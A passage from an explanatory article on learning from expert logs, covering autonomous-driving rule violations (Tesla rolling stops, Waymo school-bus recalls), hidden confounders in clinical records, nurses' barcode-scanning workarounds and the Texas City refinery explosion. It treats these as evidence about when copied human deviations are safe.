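| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than plain cloning. Over all scenes, it did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance. So the penalty helped where the log had few examples, and copying worked about as well in ordinary traffic. All the tests ran in a simulator where other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

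In one scene, similar to the stopped truck, a pedestrian got out of a double-parked car. The imitating policy passed too close and hit the pedestrian, while the combined policy left enough room. Lu and colleagues suggest that an imitator has no particular reason to avoid a small collision if the rest of its path looks human.

But the reward did not cover lanes or traffic rules. The combined policy had only the drivers' example to keep it in its lane, and the reward could outweigh that example. The researchers sorted 40 failures of each of the two policies by type. In seven of the combined policy's failures, the car crashed after moving into the wrong lane or merging badly. None of the imitator's failures were of this type. Developers can add traffic rules to the reward, but they then have to decide how much each one counts.

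### Rule-following in newer systems

Two studies from 2026 measure rule-following directly. In one, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm trained a vision-language-action model on human driving. This kind of network passes camera images and a route through a language model and produces a path for the car. The training was new in two ways. It gave moments of braking hard or pulling away up to 15 times as much weight as ordinary ones, and it required the network to report the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line.

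The gains were small. At red lights, the share of planned paths that overshot the stop line fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but at green lights, the network planned to stop for no reason 3.9% of the time, up from 3.2%. The researchers give no margins of error. They tested the plans against recorded drives without letting the network drive, so the tests could not show whether its errors would compound.

The test counted a planned path as overshooting only if it crossed the line and the human driver had stayed behind it. If the human ran the light and the network planned to do the same, the test recorded no violation, so it measures how well the network copies drivers who obey rather than how often the network obeys.

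*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners against the rule itself. Its simulator had 34 kinds of traffic sign and 5,800 test scenes, designed so that a car that ignored the sign would usually violate it. On some maps, for example, the shortest route to the destination went down a street the car could not legally enter. A planner succeeded if it obeyed the sign and reached the destination.

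Standard planners managed this in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. PlanT-2, which learns by imitation, scored 5.9%. Planners that don't rely on imitation also scored low, with about 3% for those trained by reinforcement learning and between 7% and 9% for hand-written car-following rules. None of the planners had explicit access to the rules that the signs impose.

The researchers then trained PlanT-2 further on about 29,000 examples of compliant driving and gave it the signs as input. Its score rose to 72.3%. It disobeyed a sign in only 3.4% of scenes, and most of its remaining failures were crashes or wrong turns. To check that it was responding to the signs, they hid each sign's content and ran it again on a sample of scenes. Compliance fell from 90% to 29%. It dropped for every sign except the crosswalk sign, which the model still obeyed every time because its input still included the road markings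 and the pedestrians.

So a system can learn to follow rules by imitation if its teachers follow them and the recorded state includes the relevant sign. The teachers here, though, were other planners rather than people, and the researchers had forced them in software to obey the signs. The benchmark also can't distinguish a good deviation from a bad one, because it counts every departure from the target sign as a failure.

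### Tesla's rolling stop, first programmed and then learned

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign, look, and continue without quite halting. In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of FSD test drivers software that did the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, lists the conditions. The car would roll through only if all of them held:

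- the feature was on in the car's FSD settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign;
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

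If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature with a software update. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Musk maintained that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear. But Tesla's own notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, says that entering such an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

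Engineers programmed this deviation together with its checks, which made it safer in that respect than a copy of human driving, which might reproduce the rolling stop without the check for other road users. It does reasonably well on the first three questions for judging a deviation. A stop sign is there to make drivers give way, the car checked for anyone it should give way to, and plenty of drivers would accept the practice. The fourth question is harder because a pedestrian whom the cameras miss may step out expecting the car to stop, and a full stop gives more time to correct the mistake. Tesla knew of no crashes, but this is weak evidence of safety because the recall report doesn't give the number of times cars had rolled through stop signs.

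Tesla later replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a network that learns from video. According to Fortune (2025), the change reached city driving in early 2024 and highways at the end of September that year. The rolling stop came back in the 2023 demonstration of the new version, and this time nobody had programmed it. The car news site InsideEVs described the car slowing at a stop sign and crossing the painted line without stopping.

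During a demo drive of Tesla's FSD Beta V12, Elon Musk said that about 5% of people come to a complete stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that a colleague corrected him to 0.5%. Tesla showed no data, and it isn't clear whether the figure means that drivers stop completely at one stop sign in 200 or that one driver in 200 always does. In the first case, a system that copied drivers exactly would stop completely at about one stop sign in 200. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to stop because regulators insisted on it.

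Tesla could switch off the programmed feature with one update, but to remove a learned habit, the developer has to change the training examples, perhaps by giving the few full stops much more weight, and then test whether the habit has gone. The old software was also written to roll only when the road was clear, whereas nobody can tell from inspecting a network under what conditions the car will roll.

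Tesla has since argued that regulators should adapt to learned driving. *Article 39*, its undated filing for European approval, describes a network that imitates good human driving and calls it "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla asks permission for the system to exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic. To support this request, it sampled 708 moments when the system was over the limit and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This comparison uses the surrounding drivers as the standard, including those who are speeding.

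The filing also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, time of day or heavy traffic, and people may switch the system on when driving is easy. If the figures hold up, they are evidence that copying drivers reduces crashes overall, but they don't show that any particular deviation is safe.

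### Waymo's assertive driving and the school buses

Waymo's cars used to be known for extreme caution. Bindley reports that by late 2025, people in San Francisco had seen them accelerate the moment a pedestrian was past the front of the car and change lanes without signalling. In September, police south of the city stopped one after an illegal U-turn. Ludwick, the product director, said that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic and the company could not expand in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

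Neither Ludwick nor the article makes clear how much of the new driving style engineers programmed and how much the cars learned from drivers. Waymo researchers have published work on imitation, including the paper by Lu and colleagues, but that doesn't establish what runs in the taxis. The company had clearly chosen to make its cars more assertive, but that doesn't mean it chose each violation, and Ludwick would not discuss individual ones.

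One resident, Cossette Drossler, told Bindley that she makes rolling stops, but "only if it's safe". She had heard of a Waymo doing the same and didn't entirely trust it to judge the risk. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

Across 100 million driverless miles, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. But those miles include the years when the cars drove more cautiously, so the figure doesn't show whether the newer, assertive style is as safe. A low crash rate also doesn't mean that the cars obey rules that protect people from rare events.

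The school bus rule is one such rule. Drivers must stop for a bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because a child may run across the road. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

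In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, and NHTSA has not yet found that the update failed.

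Coglianese says the defect could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. A careful driver does the same with a delivery truck, stopping to look before going around it. Doing this with a school bus is dangerous even if the road looks clear, because a child may be out of sight. A system that learns to pass stopped vehicles therefore also has to learn which ones it must wait for. None of these reports links the violations to the assertive style or to copied driving, so the resemblance to how people pass delivery trucks may be a coincidence.

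### Federal inquiries into Tesla's driving software

In October 2025, NHTSA also opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, after reports that they had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives a total of 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Such an evaluation can lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable risk.

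NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a newer inquiry, into a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened the petition for evaluation on 9 October 2026. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and is based on four reports, three of them from social media and none involving a crash. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate.

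Reports of deaths have continued. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly US crashes from federal filings. The filings do not always distinguish FSD from Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, and the published versions are redacted. A car may run a stop sign because it has learned to roll through like the drivers it copied, or because it never detected the sign. The first fault calls for different training examples and the second for better perception. An outsider can't tell from a redacted record which fault a crash involved.

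## Clinical records: what the clinician saw and the record omits

A hospital record leaves out much of what a doctor sees and hears at the bedside, whereas a car's cameras capture much of what its driver could see. The record holds vital signs, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions, but seldom how ill the patient looked. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) point out that clinicians rely on such observations, and on conversations with patients, when choosing a treatment. Hospitals rarely store either as coded data.

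*Hidden information* is anything the expert saw and acted on that the log omits. If it also affects the outcome, as a sign of serious illness usually does, statisticians call it an *unobserved confounder*.

### One hundred patients and an unrecorded sign

Suppose a guideline tells doctors to give intravenous fluid to patients with a certain infection. A hundred patients arrive whose records look identical. The doctor listens to every patient's lungs and hears crackling in twenty of them, which suggests that fluid is already collecting there. She withholds intravenous fluid from only those twenty and doesn't record what she heard. Assume she is right each time.

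A developer then trains a policy on the records by behavioural cloning. The 100 patients look identical in the records, and 80 of them received fluid, so the best-fitting policy gives each patient fluid with probability 0.8. On average, it treats 64 of the 80 patients who need fluid and withholds it from 4 of the 20 who should not receive it.

| Who decides | Needed fluid and got it (of 80) | Rightly went without (of 20) | Correct decisions |
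|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written rule | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Clone | 64 | 4 | 68 |

The clone deviates as often as the doctor, but mostly for the wrong patients. If it always takes the more probable action instead, it gives everyone fluid despite the doctor's twenty deviations and scores 80, the same as the rule.

Even if the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad, deviating from the rule at random never does less harm than the better of two blanket policies, always following the rule or never giving fluid. If each infusion wrongly withheld counts as one unit of harm and each one wrongly given as $w$ units, the clone's 16 mistakes of each kind total $16 + 16w$, and the rule's 20 wrongly given infusions total $20w$. The clone therefore does less harm than the rule only if $w$ is above 4. But in that case never giving fluid does less harm than the clone, at 80 units.

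In general, a clone averages the expert's policy over whatever it cannot see:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s, u)$$

- $s$ is the state as the log describes it, and $a$ is an action.
- $u$ is the hidden information, here whether the patient's lungs crackle.
- $P(u \mid s)$ is how common each value of $u$ is among patients whose records look like $s$.
- $\pi_E(a \mid s, u)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ when she knows both $s$ and $u$.
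- $\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the clone takes that action.

The sum for withholding fluid is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. Records of ten million similar patients would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

A better record would help, even if it only included something correlated with the sign. Suppose it shows low blood oxygen for 16 of the 20 patients with crackles and for 8 of the 80 without. A clone that uses the oxygen reading gets about 82 decisions right, or 88 if it always takes the more probable action. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) suggests two routine blood measurements, haematocrit and haemoglobin, as similar stand-ins for congestion in patients with heart failure.

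### Crediting treatment for the patient's condition

Offline reinforcement learning also uses outcomes, so it might seem able to show that the doctor was right. Suppose the same hundred patients would fare as follows.

| Patients | Survivors if given fluid | Survivors if not |
|---|---|---|
| 80 without the sign | 72 | 64 |
| 20 with the sign | 10 | 14 |

Under the doctor's choices, 72 patients survive with fluid and 14 without, 86 in all. The record contains only these outcomes, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other treatment. It shows that 90% of patients who received fluid survived, against 70% of those who did not. A learner that attributes the whole difference to fluid estimates that fluid adds 20 percentage points to anyone's chance of survival. It gives fluid to everybody and predicts 90 survivors, but only 82 live. The difference came partly from the hidden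 sign, because the doctor withheld fluid from patients who were already sicker.

Namkoong and colleagues describe a starker case, in which the treatment has no effect. A hidden coin toss determines whether each patient recovers. At each decision, doctors have, say, a two-thirds chance of treating a patient who will recover and a one-third chance of treating one who won't. Among patients treated at all five decisions, those who recover therefore outnumber those who don't by $2^5$, or 32, to 1. However much data it had, a standard method would estimate that always treating leads to recovery 97% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

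Since no method can remove this bias from the records alone, Namkoong and colleagues calculate how bad it could be. They use a number, $\Gamma$ (gamma), to limit how much hidden information can change the odds of treatment. In the coin example, the odds are 2 to 1 for lucky patients and 1 to 2 for the others, so $\Gamma$ is 4. For a given $\Gamma$, their method finds the worst and best results a new policy could have. They tried it on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and let the hidden factor influence only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. The method could establish that giving antibiotics was better with $\Gamma$ as high as 5.6, while a simpler calculation failed above 1.75.

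Neither calculation would work for the doctor in the hundred-patient example, because she always acts on the crackles, which makes $\Gamma$ infinite. The more consistently an expert acts on a sign that her records omit, the less a learner can conclude from the outcomes in them.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known early attempt to learn treatment from hospital records was the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. According to Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the reward was 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died. Komorowski and colleagues grouped similar patient conditions into states in 500 different ways and learned a policy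 for each grouping. To be cautious, they compared the policies by the lower end of the 95% confidence range for each one's estimated value, and kept the policy that scored highest.

The AI Clinician's developers estimated a new policy's value without trying it on anyone by reweighting the recorded patients. A patient counts for more if the new policy would probably have chosen the treatment that the doctors gave. At each step of the stay, the patient's weight is multiplied by the new policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment divided by the doctors' probability, so the weight can become extreme. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 at each of five steps, the weight is $3^5$, or 243. A few patients can then dominate the result. Riachi and colleagues warn that the effective sample is much smaller than the number of patients, and that the version of the method used for the AI Clinician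 limits the extreme weights but introduces some bias. They also note that a reward based only on survival leaves out other aims, such as a shorter stay or lower cost.

A confidence range accounts for chance but not for information missing from the records. If doctors chose doses partly by how ill patients looked, and the records left that out, all 500 policies came from the same distorted comparison, and picking the best of them would not correct the distortion.

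Riachi and colleagues also report a criticism of a related sepsis system that Raghu and colleagues built in 2017. That system lost reward when a patient's organ-failure score was high or rising. It recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, which its designers attributed to a shortage of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues argued instead that doctors had treated severe cases aggressively, and those patients earned low rewards because they were so ill. The records contained no untreated severe cases to show that less treatment was worse.

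This can happen whenever the experts all make the same choice, because the log then contains no other choice to compare with theirs. It doesn't require hidden information, since the organ-failure score was in the data.

### Penalising what the record cannot settle

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, try to make a learner cautious wherever hidden information could change the answer. Their method is needed because more than one explanation can fit the same log. The hundred records above fit at least two. In the first, there is no hidden sign, fluid raises everyone's survival from 70% to 90%, and the doctor withheld it at random. In the second, survival follows the table. Both explanations produce the same records, but if everyone received fluid, 90 patients would survive under the first and 82 under the second.

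Pace and colleagues call this kind of disagreement *delphic uncertainty*. To measure it, they train several models on the same log. Each model invents its own hidden factor, has to reproduce the recorded treatments and outcomes, and then estimates how good each action would be under a new policy. The learner subtracts a penalty where the estimates differ:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\big[Q_w(s,a)\big]$$

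- $Q(s,a)$ is the learner's ordinary estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $Q_w(s,a)$ is the estimate according to model $w$, and $\mathrm{Var}_w$ is the variance of these estimates across models.
- $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is.
- $Q'(s,a)$ is the cautious estimate that the learner uses instead.

In a sepsis simulation, the researchers hid whether each patient had diabetes. The measured uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the one treatment whose results depended on diabetes, and more data did not reduce it.

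They then used records of more than 33,000 real stays in intensive care. To control which information was hidden, they deleted columns that affect doctors' choices, such as age, weight and diagnosis. The scores below estimate how well each policy would treat patients. Higher scores are better, and the margins of error range from 0.5 to 1.7 points.

| Columns deleted | Behavioural cloning | Ordinary offline reinforcement learning | With the delphic penalty |
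|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| All 14 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

Deleting all 14 columns lowered the score of ordinary offline reinforcement learning by 8.9 points, and adding the penalty recovered about a third of that. The penalty also made offline reinforcement learning clearly better than cloning, which it had only matched before. But nobody treated a patient with these policies. Pace and colleagues calculated the scores from the records, using the deleted columns to correct for the bias that deleting them had introduced. They couldn't correct in this way for what the hospital never recorded, and they say that important facts about patients were missing from the start. Six clinicians also compared the policies' choices without knowing which policy had made them, and their rankings supported the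 method. However, they judged simulated patients on paper, so they couldn't examine anyone.

Caution also has limits, because a penalty can steer a system away from a treatment it cannot judge but can't identify the twenty patients with crackling lungs. Without data on that sign or a stand-in for it, no policy in that example gets more than 80 decisions right.

Gutman and colleagues set out a procedure for building treatment recommenders from records, in which the system would hand such cases back to a clinician. They stress that no test on the data can rule out hidden confounding, so the developer has to assume some amount of hidden influence and work out the range of effects the treatment could then have. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system makes no recommendation. For the hundred patients, that would leave the decision with the doctor, who can listen to their chests.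 But this happens only if the developer assumed enough hidden influence, and Gutman and colleagues advise settling such questions with clinicians who know how the decision is made.

The researchers applied the procedure to patients hospitalized with acute heart failure whose kidneys then began to fail. Doctors must decide how aggressively to treat these patients with diuretics, which relieve congestion but can leave the organs with too little blood flow. The estimates suggested that the system's recommendations would improve on current practice.

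Gutman and colleagues deliberately chose a question without clear guidelines. Where a clear guideline exists, nearly everyone follows it, so the records contain little evidence about the alternative. This makes it hard to learn from deviations, because the rare departures from the guideline provide the only comparison and are also the cases most likely to have had a special, unrecorded reason.

### Whether doctors' departures are any good

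Real doctors, unlike the one in the example, are sometimes wrong. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, imagines a medical community that prescribes statins based only on cholesterol levels. A system that imitated these doctors would not account for whether patients later had heart attacks. Weisenthal still sees some value in imitation, because departing from standard practice can cause its own problems, but he warns against training chatbots to imitate medical notes.

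The most detailed evidence on real departures from guidelines comes from *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022), a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners such as warfarin cut the risk of stroke by about two-thirds but more than double the risk of major bleeding, so doctors have to choose whom to treat. Guidelines from 2006 onwards recommended using the CHADS2 score to decide. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke.

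The researchers followed about 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US health system for veterans between 2002 and 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score and took that as the date when the doctor began to use it. Before then, doctors treated about half their patients, and their choices depended little on what the score would have been. Afterwards, the prescription rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-risk ones. Doctors who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

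To judge these departures, Abaluck and colleagues used machine learning on patient data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin reduces strokes in different kinds of patient. The trials assigned the drug at random, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for prescribing it could not distort the comparison. Warfarin prevented about six strokes per hundred patients among those who benefited a lot, and three per hundred among those who benefited little.

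By this standard, the doctors had chosen patients about as well as random selection would. Making every doctor aware of the score would prevent only 1% more strokes for each bleed caused. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would prevent 14% more, and a guideline that used all the trial evidence on who benefits would prevent 22% more.

These figures depend on the assumption that doctors were not acting on relevant information missing from the trial data. Abaluck and colleagues tested this assumption by adding facts from the veterans' records that predict bleeding, falls and failure to take medicine. These facts explained very little of what the doctors did. But the test could include only facts that someone had recorded. A doctor may withhold warfarin because a patient stumbled on his way into the room or said he would never remember the tablets,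 and neither is necessarily recorded.

The case against the doctors is weakest on bleeding. They often cite frailty and multiple illnesses as reasons to withhold warfarin, but the trials did not show conclusively which patients it harms most. The calculation therefore captures little of the benefit of withholding it from a patient unusually likely to bleed.

The record also cannot show what a good deviation prevented. If a doctor withholds warfarin from a patient who would have bled to death on it, the patient's record looks like those of thousands of others who did not bleed. The record would, however, include any stroke the patient had without the drug.

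This reply can justify any single departure, but it is much less convincing for 40% of them. The unrecorded reasons would have to be very common and almost unrelated to the illnesses, falls and missed medicines in the record. The doctors had also earlier tended to treat about half their patients whatever the score, which looks more like custom than careful tailoring to each patient.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each justified departure from the rule adds one correct decision and each unjustified one removes one, so a group of experts beats the rule only if more than half of their departures are justified. All twenty of the invented doctor's departures were. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that most of the departures they studied were not justified by any difference between patients that they could measure.

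### Barcode scanning and its workarounds

Nurses' deviations are easier to watch than doctors' reasoning. Many hospitals require nurses to scan each medicine's barcode and then the patient's wristband, so that software can check both against the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this scanning at five US hospitals. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, joined meetings and analysed a month of logs from four of them.

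The study found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, including dead batteries, chewed wristbands, carts too big for the room and patients who were asleep. Nurses overrode the system for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they charted. The software asks for a reason each time, but for roughly three-quarters of the medicine overrides, nurses recorded only that the barcode would not scan, not whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault.

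Koppel and colleagues say that workarounds may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. A nurse who gives an urgently needed drug without stopping to scan it is making a deliberate trade-off, and many people would agree with her. But scanning also catches mistakes. In one year at the four hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were about to do after 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient. Hospitals have no comparable count of the harm that nurses avoided by not stopping to scan.

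In the Dutch study *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), observers accompanied nurses as they gave 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. In 78% of the errors the patient did not get a medicine that was due, in 8% the patient got a drug that had not been ordered, and in 6% the dose was wrong.

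The association between workarounds and errors is evidence against treating nurses' workarounds as expert adaptations, though it does not establish that the workarounds caused the errors. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the same doses in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* to find out when workarounds happen. Nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of the doses. The odds were more than five times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer, and they were also higher in the evening. A nurse with too many patients may both skip scans and miss doses. Workload would then be a confounder, and a system trained on the scanning log alone would have no data on it.

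### Records that only look compliant

An override at least leaves a mark. Several of the workarounds that Koppel and colleagues describe leave a record that looks like perfect compliance:

- Nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, clipboards, belt rings or their own sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristband.
- They scanned one package several times when the dose came in several packages, on the assumption that the others were the same.
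- They scanned labels that they had already removed from the medicine.
- They charted a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it.
- They charted a full dose when they had given part of one.

The researchers' evidence for the first four came from observation, interviews and staff meetings, not the logs. Conformance checking would pass a doorframe scan because the log shows the right steps in the right order.

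A system trained on such records learns that a successful scan means the nurse was beside the right patient. If a hospital used the system to decide which doses need a second check, it would rate a doorframe scan as safe, even though that scan cannot catch a medicine being given to the wrong patient, the error scanning is meant to catch.

False doses are worse because they corrupt the record of the action itself. In one of Koppel's examples, the pharmacy supplies a 10 mg syringe of morphine for a patient whose doctor ordered 4 mg. The nurse correctly gives 4 mg but leaves the charted dose at 10 mg, because changing the entry takes extra steps. A clone trained on charted doses would learn to give two and a half times what the patient received. Offline reinforcement learning would attribute the patient's good outcome to the 10 mg dose and treat that dose as safe.

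A developer who wants only compliant examples might delete every override, but this could make the data worse. It would remove the records of nurses who admitted that a wristband was missing and keep those of nurses who scanned a copy on the doorframe. Comparing sources works better for some entries. Checking the doctor's order would expose the morphine dose, and two scans a few seconds apart for patients in different rooms would suggest that a nurse was using copies. A single scan of a copy at the right time would pass both checks, and someone would have to follow the nurse on her round to find it.

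## Industrial control logs: habits whose accidents are too rare to show in the data

Refineries, power stations and chemical plants keep fuller records of work than hospitals do. Their control systems store readings from hundreds of instruments every few seconds, along with the commands that operators give. These logs still omit some of what operators know. They can also make a dangerous habit look safe, because the worst accidents are so rare that operators can keep up the habit for years without having one.

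### What a plant log contains

Most entries are measurements, such as temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level. The rest record what operators did:

- A *set point* is the value that an automatic controller tries to hold, such as a temperature of 150 degrees. The log shows each change to it.
- *Valve movements* show how far each valve opened, and whether a controller moved it (automatic mode) or an operator did (manual mode).
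- An *alarm acknowledgement* shows that an operator responded to a warning, usually by pressing a button that silences it.
- An *interlock* stops equipment automatically at a dangerous limit. The log may show that someone bypassed it, though the permit for doing so is usually a separate document.

The logs usually don't record why an operator acted. She may acknowledge an alarm because she has fixed the problem, because she expected the alarm, or because it sounds all day. *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) reports that the refinery made this cut with software from Emerson, an automation supplier. The figure is Emerson's own, but if it is roughly right, the refinery could prevent or do without most of the earlier alarms. An acknowledgement in the older logs would then be poor evidence that anyone had weighed a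 danger.

Plant logs also tend to omit manual valve changes and instructions given by radio. The measurements they do contain can be wrong, as they were in the best-documented case of a dangerous operating habit.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives the fullest account.

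Operators were starting up a 170-foot distillation tower, which separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Its level instrument covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. The written procedure called for filling the tower until the instrument read 50%, or about 6.5 feet of liquid, but the night shift filled it until the reading was 99.9%.

The day shift resumed the startup shortly before 10 a.m. and fed liquid in for about three hours without letting any out, partly because of a muddled instruction about which storage tanks were full. By 1:04 p.m. the level reading had fallen to 78%, or about 7.9 feet, while the actual level was 158 feet. Relief valves then opened, and flammable liquid spurted from a stack open to the air. At about 1:20 p.m. the vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. The dead were all contract workers in or near trailers close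 to the unit, and none was needed for the startup.

The backup high-level alarm never sounded, and the glass gauge for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The main high-level alarm was on throughout, but operators expected that because they routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it. The tower had no interlock to stop the feed when the level got too high.

The CSB examined control-system records of 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the fatal one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the instrument's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators often ran the outlet valve in manual mode, though the procedure required automatic.

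Operators filled the tower high to protect its furnace, which could be seriously damaged if the liquid level ran too low. The level tended to swing sharply during a startup, and a high level left room for those swings. The alarm records support this explanation. The high-level alarm went off 65 times and stayed on for more than 50 hours in total, while the low-level alarm went off nine times and stayed on for about five hours.

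The operators had a sensible reason for overfilling the tower, but no way to do it safely. Once the liquid rose above the instrument's range, they had no ready way to tell how much the tower held. BP had also not trained them on the dangers of overfilling, so they didn't understand the risk they were taking to avoid a hazard they did understand.

### What eighteen uneventful startups can show

The 18 earlier startups had all ended without an explosion. To see how much reassurance this offers, let $p$ be the chance of an accident in one startup, and assume that it is the same every time and that startups don't affect one another. The chance of $n$ uneventful startups in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of $p$ at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

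$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 18 startups the exact formula gives 15.3%, or more than one in seven. This is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record, and the actual risk may have been much lower.

| Uneventful startups | 95% upper bound on the risk per startup | Time to collect them at this tower |
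|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | 5 years |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 263 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7,900 years |

To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 uneventful startups, and this tower had fewer than four a year. A company with a thousand towers could collect that many in about eight years, but it could pool them only if the towers, crews and habits were similar enough.

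The 15.3% figure also understates how high the risk could be. Four of the 18 earlier startups stayed within the instrument's range, so they provide no evidence that overfilling is safe. The other 14 are consistent with a risk as high as 19.3%. The assumption that the risk stays constant is also doubtful, because each startup is more dangerous than the last if nobody cleans the gauge.

Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Suppose that overfilling earns one point per startup by preventing a harmful swing in level, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident with a penalty of 100,000 points. On average, overfilling then loses about 99 points per startup. But a log of 18 startups has a 98% chance of containing no accident, and the average in such a log is a gain of one point. An algorithm trained on it would rate overfilling as worthwhile and have no data to correct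 that estimate.

### How practice drifts towards danger

A run of good outcomes can also change what people regard as safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986 with seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any such damage. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan argued that they weren't knowingly breaking rules, because they had assessed the damage through NASA's official reviews and judged it acceptable.

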